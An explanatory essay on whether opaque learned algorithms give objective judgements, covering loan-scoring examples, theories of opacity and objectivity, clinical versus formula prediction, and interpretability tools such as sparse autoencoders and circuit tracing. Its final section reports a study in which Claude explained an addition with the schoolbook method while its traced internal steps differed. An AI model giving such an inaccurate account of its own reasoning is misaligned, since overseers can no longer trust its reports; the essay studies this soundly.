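# Opaque learned algorithms and whether their judgements are objective

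## Learned algorithms, opacity and five meanings of objectivity

A learned algorithm is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, with its details derived from data rather than written by a person. Banks use such rules to score loan applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals to suggest diagnoses. Spam filters, search engines and credit card fraud detection also use them. Many of these rules are opaque, meaning that the people who use them, the people they affect and sometimes the people who built them cannot say why a given input led to a given output. People often consider the outputs objective because a computer produced them from numbers, seemingly without interference from anyone's mood or prejudice. Whether the outputs deserve this reputation depends on how the rules are made, what anyone can find out about them, and what "objective" means.

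### From a written rule to a learned one

An algorithm is a procedure definite enough for a machine to carry out. In traditional software, a person writes it. For example, a bank's policy might be to lend to applicants who owe less than half their annual income and have spent at least a year in their current job. Somebody chose those two thresholds and can defend or change them. Under this policy, an applicant who earns 30,000 a year, owes 12,000 (40% of her income) and has spent one year in her current job would get the loan.

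With a learned algorithm, also called a model, the bank begins from its records of past loans. For each borrower these contain the income, the debts and the years in the job at the time of the application, and whether the borrower went on to repay on time. Repayment is the target here, meaning the recorded quantity that the model has to predict. The developers then choose a general form for the rule and leave some numbers in it blank. Those numbers are the parameters. One simple form multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

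$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_1 \cdot \text{income} + w_2 \cdot \text{debts} + w_3 \cdot \text{years}$$

During training, a second algorithm, the learning algorithm, sets the parameters. It starts from arbitrary values, computes a score for every past borrower, measures how far the scores are from what the borrowers did, and shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that reduces the total error. It repeats this until further shifts barely reduce the error.

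Suppose training ends with $b = 0.2$, $w_1 = 0.05$, $w_2 = -0.08$ and $w_3 = 0.15$, with money counted in thousands. For the applicant, $z = 0.2 + 1.5 - 0.96 + 0.15 = 0.89$, which gives a score of 0.71. The bank reads this as a 71% chance that she will repay on time. To turn the score into a decision, the bank needs a threshold, the score above which it treats a case differently. If the threshold is 0.75, the bank turns her down. Two more years in the same job would have raised her score to 0.77 and got her the loan.

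Nobody chose the parameter value 0.15. As Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers pick the kind of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but they typically do not pick the parameter values, so they do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. Zednik regards this as a strength as well as a cost, because training often finds subtle solutions that a programmer would be unlikely to think of. With four parameters, the model is about as easy to read as the written policy. Models in practical use can have vastly more, and the parameters can interact, so that no single number has a meaning as plain as "credit for each year in the job".

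Here, "judgement" means a model's output about a particular case, whether a score, a label, a ranking or a written verdict. The word does not imply that the model deliberates.

### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

If the bank's model were a large one, the applicant might ask why she scored 0.71 and get no useful answer. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of this opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or a state conceals how its system works. The second is technical illiteracy, since the applicant might be unable to read the model even if the bank published all of it. The third comes from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate, and here even the bank's own engineers may be unable to explain the score. These sources call for different remedies. A duty to disclose would end the secrecy,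 and a competent adviser could make up for the applicant's lack of training, but neither would help much with a model that experts cannot understand. The common term "black box" does not distinguish between the three, since people use it for any system whose inputs and outputs they can see but whose workings they cannot.

The philosophy of computer simulation offers a more exact definition. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowing the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, so the same model can be opaque to an applicant but clear to an engineer, or opaque to the engineer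 today and clear after a month of study. Not everyone uses the word this way. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that it can refer either to a property of AI systems or to the epistemic situation of the people who face them.

Read literally, the definition makes a process opaque to anyone who does not know every relevant element, so its strictness depends on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys's example is a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to matter. Zednik applies the point to a system for assessing loan risk, using roles from Tomsett and colleagues (2018). The clerk who enters an application has to know what the fields mean and which output to pass on. An engineer who maintains the system has to know about the variables between input and output. The other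 roles are the applicant, the past borrowers whose records supplied the training data, and the examiner who checks the system against privacy and discrimination law. Knowing the parameter values would not satisfy all of these people. It often does not satisfy even the developers, who can usually look up every value but are still, Zednik says, among the first to ask for an explanation. A workable definition of opacity is therefore a given person's inability to know the facts about a system that matter for assessing its output.

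What might those facts be? Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of training and asks what a skilled person could still fail to see. Creel names three things:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the overall algorithm, the high-level rule that connects inputs with outputs. In the small example this is the formula above together with its four values.
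- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries that rule out. The bank's program might, say, treat a blank in the "years" field as a zero, which nobody could guess from the formula.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data, such as a clerk typing 1 where the form said 11.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others, and the examples support this. Cosmologists who knew which model two standard software packages were meant to compute implemented it in both, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not known about. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which nobody can detect by reading the program. Creel also classes the risk scores that courts use in bail and sentencing under run transparency. If such a score uses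 the number of past arrests, and the police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, the bias is in the data, and someone who inspects only the algorithm or the code will miss it.

Machine learning complicates functional transparency because one can have it about the learning algorithm or about the rule that algorithm produces. An engineer may understand the first completely and have no idea what the second is. Tracing the computation step by step does not necessarily help. Humphreys had suggested in earlier work that a computation would become transparent if it were slow enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that examining a long program this way could take longer than a human lifetime, and that even a complete trace might not reveal how the steps combine to give the result.

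### Five meanings of "objective"

Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, says that all uses of the word "objective" share the force of "I endorse this and you should too", and that philosophers need to find out what else the word conveys. Daston (1992), in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, complains that people slide effortlessly from the objective truth of a claim to the objective procedures behind it and on to the objective manner of the researcher. This is risky because people can trust a judgement as objective in one sense without noticing that it has earned that trust only in another. Douglas separates eight senses, leaving out any that nobody could check in practice, and argues that none of the eight reduces to the others. The five meanings that follow, all of which come in degrees, are a selection for this reference, not a standard list.

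The first is *a fixed procedure without discretion*. A process is objective in this sense if it produces the same outcome no matter who carries it out. Douglas calls this procedural objectivity and gives the example of a multiple-choice test, which any grader with the key will mark the same way. Daston's "mechanical objectivity", an ideal with roots in nineteenth-century science, is similar in that it forbids judgement and interpretation in reporting results. Douglas warns that although a rigid procedure removes the discretion of the person who applies it, the choice of inputs and thresholds still builds somebody's values into the procedure.

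People also call a claim objective when they mean that it is right. This is *accuracy about the world*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* calls faithfulness to facts and Daston calls the ontological aspect of objectivity. Nobody can compare a claim with the facts without using more evidence and more assumptions. Douglas instead proposes checking whether several independent methods converge on the same result, or whether people can use the result reliably to bring about something else. An applicant will either repay on time or not, so her score of 0.71 can hardly be right or wrong by itself. But one can check whether, among many applicants with scores near 0.71, about 71 in 100 repay.

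*Independence from anyone's particular values* is harder to define. Its strict version is the value-free ideal, on which scientists should minimise the influence of moral, political and personal values when they gather evidence and accept hypotheses. Richard Rudner objected in 1953, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that evidence never removes all doubt. Scientists therefore risk error whether they accept or reject a hypothesis, and how much evidence they need depends on how bad each error would be. In testing a drug, the errors are approving something harmful and withholding something that would have saved lives. Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists can avoid this problem by reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others, much as a model outputs a score and a bank sets the threshold. Douglas replies that values enter long before the final decision,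 for instance when researchers classify doubtful data. She prefers a weaker requirement, detachment, which forbids substituting wishes for evidence but allows people to treat some errors as worse than others. She also recognises value-neutrality, which means taking a balanced position among values in legitimate dispute. An output can meet either of these weaker standards without meeting the strict one.

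Another meaning is *agreement among independent judges*. If competent observers look at the same thing and report the same result, the result does not depend on the quirks of any one of them. Douglas calls this concordant objectivity. Daston's "aperspectival objectivity", the removal of individual idiosyncrasies, has the same aim. Unlike following a procedure, this kind of objectivity lets observers use their own judgement freely, and Douglas thinks agreement is more impressive when they do. But a group can share a blind spot. Independence matters a great deal for models, because a thousand copies of one model will always agree, so we learn nothing from their agreement.

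The last meaning is *openness to criticism*. Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that the social character of inquiry secures the objectivity of science. She wrote, in a sentence that Douglas quotes, "A method of inquiry is objective to the degree that it permits transformative criticism." Her conditions are recognised avenues for criticism, shared standards that critics can appeal to, a community that responds to criticism, and an equal distribution of intellectual authority. The word "transformative" makes the definition demanding, because collecting complaints without ever changing anything does not qualify. Douglas adds that the conditions conflict with each other, because shared standards require some limit on who takes part, while a group whose members are too alike will overlook their common biases.

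### One score under different tests

Now suppose the applicant has worked for the same employer for ten years and moved to a new post there a year ago. The form asks for years in the current job, so the clerk correctly enters 1. Any other clerk would do the same and get 0.71, and the process is faultless as a fixed procedure.

It may still be inaccurate about people like her. The bank presumably cares about steady earnings and uses years in the current job as a measurable proxy. This proxy is misleading for someone who has just changed posts within a firm. Entering ten years instead of one would raise her score to 0.90. If about 90 in 100 such applicants do repay, then 0.71 is too low for them, even if the scores are accurate on average over everyone who applies. A loan officer who knows the employer might judge her case accurately on instinct, but without a fixed procedure, another officer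 might judge it differently.

The lending threshold depends on how a bank weighs wrongly refusing good borrowers against losing money on bad loans. Even if 0.71 were exactly right, a bank more concerned about wrongful refusals could set the threshold at 0.70 and lend to her on the same score and evidence. Agreement between banks can also mislead. Two other banks may also score her at about 0.71, but this does little to confirm the score if all three bought the model from the same supplier.

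She might complain. If the bank cannot act on the complaint, its process falls short on openness to criticism, however consistently the clerks apply it. Letting a manager overrule the score would make the process more open, but it would also bring back personal discretion. The bank could instead count years with the employer for every applicant and retrain the model. That would keep the procedure fixed, but somebody would first have to find out how the "years" field affected the model's scores.

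## Why following a fixed procedure came to count as objective

In the loan example, any clerk who follows the form gets a score of 0.71. For many people, that is enough to make the score objective, whether or not it is accurate about the applicant. In the eighteenth century, however, many scientists expected an expert to interpret and even correct what he saw. Scientists began to see interpretation as the main danger only in the nineteenth century. Officials and psychologists later came to prefer fixed rules for their own reasons.

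### Three ways of making a scientific picture

In *The Image of Objectivity*, the historians of science Daston and Galison (1992) trace the change through atlases, the illustrated reference books that teach anatomists, botanists and astronomers what to look for. No two livers or orchids are identical, so an atlas maker has to decide what a picture representing all of them should show.

Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published one of the most influential atlases in 1747. He propped up a skeleton and checked the position of its bones against a thin man who stood naked beside it. He then placed grids 4 feet and 40 feet from the skeleton, and had his artist draw it square by square from the point where the two grids lined up. But in the finished engravings he corrected whatever he found imperfect in the skeleton, because he wanted to show the ideal human skeleton, which might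 not exist in any actual body. He thought that recognising this ideal took long experience.

Pictures of this kind gave readers a general guide, free of the quirks of one specimen. But as the number of scientists grew, experts idealised the same things in different, sometimes contradictory ways. Galison, in *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, dates the reaction to about the 1830s, when atlas makers began to take pride in intervening as little as possible. They printed leaves directly from ink, showed snowflakes without perfect symmetry, and kept the discoloration that a microscope lens added at the edge of the image.

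For Daston and Galison, this ideal of mechanical objectivity was moral as well as technical. Scientists first used it to control their artists. For an atlas of 1901, the physician E. Ponfick had the outlines of organs recorded on a glass plate mounted over the body, then transferred to tracing paper and from there to the sheet for the watercolour. He remeasured the distances himself so that he could vouch for every line. Scientists also came to suspect themselves, because a favourite theory could distort a picture as easily as an artist's taste could. Resistance to idealised pictures began well before photographs became common in medical atlases, so photography suited this attitude but did not create it. The resulting pictures were often less legible. Galison says that instead of a clear coloured drawing of a dissected body, readers got a blurry black-and-white photograph that no medical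 student could learn from.

A photograph also shows only one individual, while an atlas is supposed to describe a whole class. Francis Galton tried to mechanise the step from individual to class. In 1878 he published composite portraits, each made by exposing a single photographic plate to pictures of several criminals. He claimed that the method had "mechanical precision", whereas no two artists agreed on what a typical face looked like. But somebody still had to choose the criminals. A learned algorithm is more like Galton's composites than like an ordinary photograph, because training also extracts a general pattern from many cases by a fixed method, and somebody has to choose the cases.

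According to Galison, the limits of strict mechanical objectivity began to show in the 1930s, when trained observers sorted stellar spectra (starlight split into its wavelengths) more accurately and consistently than any purely rule-following procedure. By the late 1940s, doctors were learning to distinguish kinds of seizure on an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and early attempts at automatic frequency analysis could not match them. Experts in solar physics had to separate real magnetic signals from artefacts of the instruments. Unlike in Albinus's time, nobody claimed that such work took a rare gift for seeing ideal forms, and a student could take a course in reading EEGs. Scientists once more had pictures and classifications they could use, but the results again depended on skills that nobody could fully write down as rules.

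Daston and Galison (2007), in *Objectivity*, call the three approaches truth-to-nature, mechanical objectivity and trained judgement, where "judgement" has its ordinary sense of a person's discretion. Christin (2016), in *From daguerreotypes to algorithms*, argues that the same distinction helps make sense of current debates about the objectivity and accountability of algorithms in expert fields. People in one bank could follow all three approaches and mean different things by calling their results objective. An analyst who deletes an unusual borrower's record because it would spoil the general pattern does something like what Albinus did. The clerk who enters 1 because the form requires it follows the mechanical ideal, and a loan officer who knows the applicant's employer relies on trained judgement.

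### Rules for people whom outsiders distrust

The spread of fixed procedures also had social causes. Daston points out that in the nineteenth century scientists increasingly had to communicate across differences of nationality, training and skill. This favoured results that did not depend on who obtained them, in extreme cases at the expense of deeper or more accurate knowledge.

The historian Theodore Porter makes a related argument about public life in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter thinks that accountants and engineers took up rigorous calculation mostly to solve their own problems, one of the biggest being distrust, rather than because it had worked so well in physics. He explains in an interview, Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, that many of these professionals would have preferred to use their expertise flexibly, with adjustments and exceptions, as doctors long did. They often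 lacked the credibility to do so in front of sceptical outsiders, so an engineer who wanted to show that a construction project was worth its cost needed a figure that seemed independent of politics and of whoever had calculated it. The resulting procedures were often more rigid than those of natural scientists, who usually keep the right to change their methods.

If Porter is right, we can infer little about a numerical rule's accuracy from an institution's decision to adopt it. The institution may have adopted the rule because it protects officials from the charge of favouritism, which it could do even if an expert using their own judgement would predict better. Not everyone who believed in numbers wanted calculation to be automatic. Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, regarded calculation as a professional art and complained about young scientists who just followed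 textbooks.

Porter still sees value in rules, which he says enforce a kind of equality because nobody can get special treatment. If a few officials could award welfare benefits according to their own sense of need, they might favour people close to them, which would be especially bad for anyone they saw as different. But rules frustrate people whose situation the rule-makers did not foresee, as the bank's form frustrates the loan applicant. Porter thinks professional discretion can temper rules in such cases.

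### Clinicians against formulas

Whether rules predict better than experts is a separate question, which psychologists have tested many times. The best-known review, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), contrasts two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, while in the mechanical method an equation, a table or a program combines them.

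Perhaps the earliest comparison of expert judgement with a fixed procedure is a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. Burgess took 21 factors, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists, who had access to the same factors, did slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole. They did much worse at predicting who would fail, and left many cases undecided.

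A formula can include expert opinion. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, Wittman combined 30 ratings into a scale, many of them psychiatrists' impressions of the patient. For the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right 90% of the time and the psychiatric staff 52%. For the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. In *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove and Lloyd single out Meehl's distinction between ways of gathering data and ways of combining them as crucial. The claim for formulas is only about how data are combined.

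Grove and Meehl report on 136 studies in which formulas and clinicians made predictions about the same people, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcy. They counted a study as a tie unless the two methods differed by at least 0.1 on a common scale, roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct predictions. The formulas did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties.

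Formulas did clearly better than clinicians in slightly less than half of the 136 studies. People often add the ties to these wins and say that formulas equalled or beat clinicians in 128. The ties are still some evidence in favour of formulas, because in most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than they did. A formula can also be much cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a decision by hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The eight studies that clinicians won had no obvious feature in common, so they are not evidence that clinicians are reliably better in any particular field.

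The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. The earlier count of 64 out of 136, or 47%, is at the top of that range. The 1996 review was a preview of the same project, so the 2000 article does not independently confirm it.

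These studies measured how well predictions matched outcomes, but not whether the people concerned could challenge a prediction or whether errors fell more heavily on some groups. All errors also count equally in a hit rate, although keeping a harmless man in prison is a different kind of mistake from releasing a dangerous one. Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict while the formula had to cover everyone. This made the comparison fairer, but their review therefore does not show how valuable it is to recognise a case that is too uncertain to call.

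Meehl himself supplied the best-known case for overruling a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday, and we then learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. We should ignore the equation. Clinicians have used this example to defend overruling formulas more generally. Grove and Meehl reply that clinician and formula are equally accurate when they agree, and that when they disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right. So if clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and the studies show that they are not.

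Grove and Meehl concede that the argument applies to disagreements as a whole. Clinicians may disagree with a formula because they have noticed something like a broken leg, but also because they weigh the same facts inconsistently, and the harm from inconsistency could outweigh the benefit of a few good decisions. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested that if research showed that inconsistency did outweigh the good decisions, clinicians should overrule a formula only in very clear cases.

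The hip cast is a clear case for overruling the formula because both the fact and its consequence are nearly certain. The loan applicant's ten years with one employer are easy to confirm, but without data nobody knows how much they improve her chance of repaying. On this reasoning, the bank should test length of employment as an input to the formula before letting an officer use it to overrule the score.

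### Galison's reply

Galison uses the word "algorist" for someone who regards human judgement as a violation of objectivity, and treats Grove and Meehl's review as a prime example of this attitude. He objects that mechanical objectivity is only one of several scientific virtues, and that these can conflict. An instrument built to be as sensitive as possible, for example, may fluctuate so much that nobody can repeat a measurement. He also argues that trained judgement outdid rules in work on spectra, EEGs and solar magnetism, so the history of the sciences is not a steady progression from impressionistic experts to mechanical rules.

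The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because Grove and Meehl allow a formula to use an expert's reading as an input. If a neurologist identifies a seizure pattern on an EEG and an equation combines this with the patient's age and history, both sides can be right. Some of Galison's examples are also out of date. Astronomers now use software to classify spectra in large surveys, particle physicists reconstruct tracks by computer, and programs flag possible seizures in EEG recordings. The failures of the 1930s and 1940s may therefore show only that nobody could yet write good enough rules. However, developers often train such programs on examples that experts have labelled, and in those cases trained judgement still sets the standard.

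Galison's point about conflicting virtues does not depend on whether algorithms or judges predict better. After the Second World War, Kodak and Ilford perfected a film that recorded the tracks of elementary particles, but they kept its composition secret, so physicists could never be completely confident that they understood the processes they were studying. Galison thinks secrecy is worse in criminal justice, where a secret risk score may affect how long someone spends in prison. Even if the score were more accurate than any judge, the defendant would have trouble contesting it.

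### Fixed rules and checkable rules

Grove and Meehl count a method as mechanical if it yields "precisely reproducible" predictions. This definition doesn't require the rule to be readable, and their review included some work in artificial intelligence and pattern recognition. But many of the formulas they defended were very simple, and Burgess's rule would fit on a sheet of paper. A prisoner who had the list of factors could recount his score, find a factor the prison had recorded wrongly, or argue that some factor should not matter. Grove and Meehl also thought a trainee or a clerk could check whether a formula worked in a new clinic by tallying its hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

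A learned model with millions of parameters leaves just as little room for discretion, and the bank could still count how often its predictions were right. But publishing the parameters would not let the applicant work through the calculation and say where it goes wrong in her case. An engineer who had to defend a cost-benefit figure could show a sceptic each step of the calculation. If the bank's own staff cannot follow the model, they can only run it again for her and get the same score of 0.71.

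## How training produces a rule that no one can read

Staff at a bank can follow a model with four parameters without much trouble. To see how a larger model becomes unreadable, it helps to start with a small one and add to it. Suppose a second bank has trained a model of the same form on its own records and got rounder numbers. With money in tens of thousands, the model is

$$z = -1 + 0.5\cdot\text{income} - 1.0\cdot\text{debts} + 0.2\cdot\text{years}$$

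An applicant who earns 40,000, owes 20,000 and has spent five years in his job has $z = -1 + 2 - 2 + 1 = 0$ and a score of 0.50. If he owed only 10,000, $z$ would be 1 and his score 0.73. He can also see from the parameters that, for every applicant, an extra 10,000 of debt cancels out an extra 20,000 of income, or five more years in the job. He may think this policy is too harsh on debt, and he can argue the point without knowing how the bank got the parameters.

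### Gradient descent

The usual learning algorithm is *gradient descent*. To decide which way and how far to shift each parameter, it calculates how fast the error would change if that parameter alone changed slightly:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the error, the fraction is the rate at which the error changes with the parameter $w$, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. With the standard measure of error for yes-or-no outcomes, the rate for one past borrower is (score − outcome) × input, where the outcome is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not.

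Suppose the man who scored 0.50 is a past borrower who repaid. For the "years" parameter the rate is (0.50 − 1) × 5 = −2.5, so with a step size of 0.01 the parameter rises from 0.2 to 0.225. In the same step the income parameter goes from 0.5 to 0.52, the debts parameter from −1.0 to −0.99 and the constant from −1 to −0.995. These changes raise his score to 0.56. The next borrower's record shifts all four parameters again, and the algorithm goes through the records many times.

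The "years" parameter changed most because 5 was the largest of his inputs. Nothing in the record showed that five years in the job had made him repay. Many such accidents cancel out over thousands of borrowers, but gradient descent will use any pattern that lowers the error on the records, whatever the reason for the pattern.

### From one formula to thousands

The four-parameter model treats an extra 10,000 of debt the same way for everybody. A *neural network* can treat it differently for different people, because it has *hidden units* between the inputs and the score. In a common design, each unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero. The network then combines what the units pass on into $z$. With three inputs and four hidden units, each unit has four parameters and the final step has five, which makes 21. In this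 invented example several of them are zero, to keep the arithmetic short:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \max(0,\; 1 + \text{income} - 2\cdot\text{debts})\\
h_2 &= \max(0,\; -4 + \text{years})\\
h_3 &= \max(0,\; -4 + 2\cdot\text{debts} - 0.2\cdot\text{years})\\
h_4 &= \max(0,\; 3 - \text{income})\\
z &= -0.5 + 0.4h_1 + 0.1h_2 - 0.5h_3 - 0.5h_4
\end{aligned}
$$

For any one applicant, some units are on and the others are off. We can drop the units that are off and simplify the rest to a single linear formula. The table shows the resulting formula for the same man at each of two levels of debt.

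| Debts | Units that are on | Formula that applies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 and 2 | $z = -0.5 + 0.4\cdot\text{income} - 0.8\cdot\text{debts} + 0.1\cdot\text{years}$ | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 2 and 3 | $z = 1.1 - 1.0\cdot\text{debts} + 0.2\cdot\text{years}$ | 0.29 |

With debts of 30,000, each year in the job counts twice as much as before, and income has dropped out of the formula. A pay rise from 40,000 to 45,000 would not change his score, but a rise past 50,000 would, because it would switch unit 1 back on. So income has no single weight in this model. Four units have 16 on/off patterns, but at most 15 can occur here, because four planes cut three-dimensional space into at most 15 pieces. A patient person could still write out all 15 formulas and know the whole rule.

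A network with two layers of 100 units has 10,601 parameters. The first layer alone can divide the possible applicants into as many as 166,751 groups, and the second can divide each of those again. An engineer can quickly work out the formula for one applicant, but it might apply only to people almost identical to him, so she learns little from it about the rule as a whole.

The individual parameters also no longer mean anything by themselves. Doubling every number inside unit 1 and halving the 0.4 that multiplies its output would leave every applicant's score unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts all of these numbers at once.

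Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as grown rather than built. They point out that, unlike a physicist working with imprecise instruments, someone studying a network knows every parameter exactly, can repeat any computation perfectly and can change any part at will, yet may still not understand how the network does its task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us".

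### Shortcuts

If no one can read the rule, developers may not notice that it relies on the wrong thing. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, defines a shortcut as an error in which a system predicts accurately by using features of the data that have little to do with what it is supposed to learn about. His example is a network that classifies medical images as cancer or non-cancer using non-medical information mistakenly left in them.

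Suppose a hospital sends its suspected cancer cases to a scanner that prints a small letter in the corner of each picture. Most pictures with the letter show cancer, and most without it don't. A network trained on these pictures can lower its error by responding to tumours or to the letter, and the letter is probably easier to detect. A network that relied on the letter would do well on new pictures from the same hospital, because they follow the same pattern, but it would fail at a hospital whose scanners print nothing.

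A doctor who saw the letter would understand this error immediately. But Ratti says that networks often use features that don't correspond to any human concept, which makes shortcuts hard to anticipate. He contrasts this with an older practice in psychiatry, where specialists help choose the measurements that go into a model, such as cortical thickness in a brain scan. Other psychiatrists can question whether cortical thickness is relevant. When a network builds its own measurements from pixels, they may not be able to tell what it has measured.

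### Several features in one unit

It is hard to work out what rule a network has learned by looking at its hidden units one at a time. An engineer could spot a shortcut if a unit came on only for pictures with a letter in the corner, but most units in large networks are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This seems to be partly due to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern of activity across units instead of a unit of its own.

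Suppose a network that reads loan applications uses unit A alone for "self-employed", unit B alone for "moved house recently", and both units together for "has a guarantor". Two units then represent three features. Unit A comes on for self-employed people and for people with guarantors, so nobody can tell from unit A alone which of the two it has responded to. A self-employed person who has just moved house also activates both units, so the network confuses them with someone who has a guarantor. If few applicants are both self-employed and recently moved, this mistake is rare, and the network needs one fewer unit.

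### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the internal mechanisms of trained networks. One of their main tools for undoing superposition is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the method assumes that each pattern of activity $x$ is the sum of a few features from a much larger stock:

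$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Each $f_j$ is the pattern for one feature, and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. The autoencoder turns $x$ into a long list of estimated strengths $z_j$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from the list. The standard version trains by gradient descent to minimise

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt pattern. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then collect the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label. Early studies of small language models (models that predict the next word of a text) found features for DNA sequences and for legal terminology.

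A plausible label does not prove that the original network uses the feature. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data made from 3,200 features they had chosen, some much more common than others. All four rebuilt the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

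TopK fixes in advance how many features can be active at once. It recovered nearly everything in an easier test, where all the features were equally common and Korznikov and colleagues had set this number correctly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98% to 23% when the number rose from 20 to 50. With a real network, researchers have to guess the number. The bias towards common features is also a concern for people with unusual cases, because the features that matter for them may be rare.

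On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted versions in which they held some of the parameters at or near random values. The restricted versions scored almost as well on how interpretable their features seemed (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on whether editing features changed the model's output as intended (0.73 against 0.72). If an autoencoder with largely random features can score this well, a good score is poor evidence that researchers have found the features a network really uses. The results don't show that the features of ordinary autoencoders are meaningless, because the restricted versions could still learn through their other parameters, and one of them only had to keep each feature's pattern fairly close to its random start.

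### Tracing circuits

Explaining an output requires knowing how the features affect each other as well as what they are. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Following a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they first trained a "replacement model", in which 30 million features stand in for many of the original's units. For each prompt, they added error terms to account for whatever the replacement got wrong. They then drew a graph of which features had raised or lowered which others on the way to the output, removed the unimportant parts, and grouped related features by hand.

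Because the graph describes the replacement, it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened or suppressed the corresponding features in Claude itself and looked at what changed. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answered Austin. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", as well as a direct connection between the two cities. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is fairly good evidence that Claude did not just retrieve a memorised sentence, since the researchers edited only the intermediate step and the answer changed to match.

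Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Better tools might raise the proportion, but only if people can understand the rules inside networks at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture and say that without it the whole project of explaining networks is intractable.

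One of the successes was the sum 36 + 59. Claude's features formed two parallel paths. One estimated the answer as "near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and something like a memorised table to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it gave the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph contained no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to produce explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

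This example shows why a correct answer with a sensible explanation can still mislead an examiner. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that reproduce a model's outputs from those that match its internal steps. Carrying the 1 always gives the right total, so it agrees with Claude's answers whenever Claude adds correctly. But it would not help anyone predict which sums Claude gets wrong. Any reasons a language model gives for a judgement may likewise fail to match the steps that produced it.

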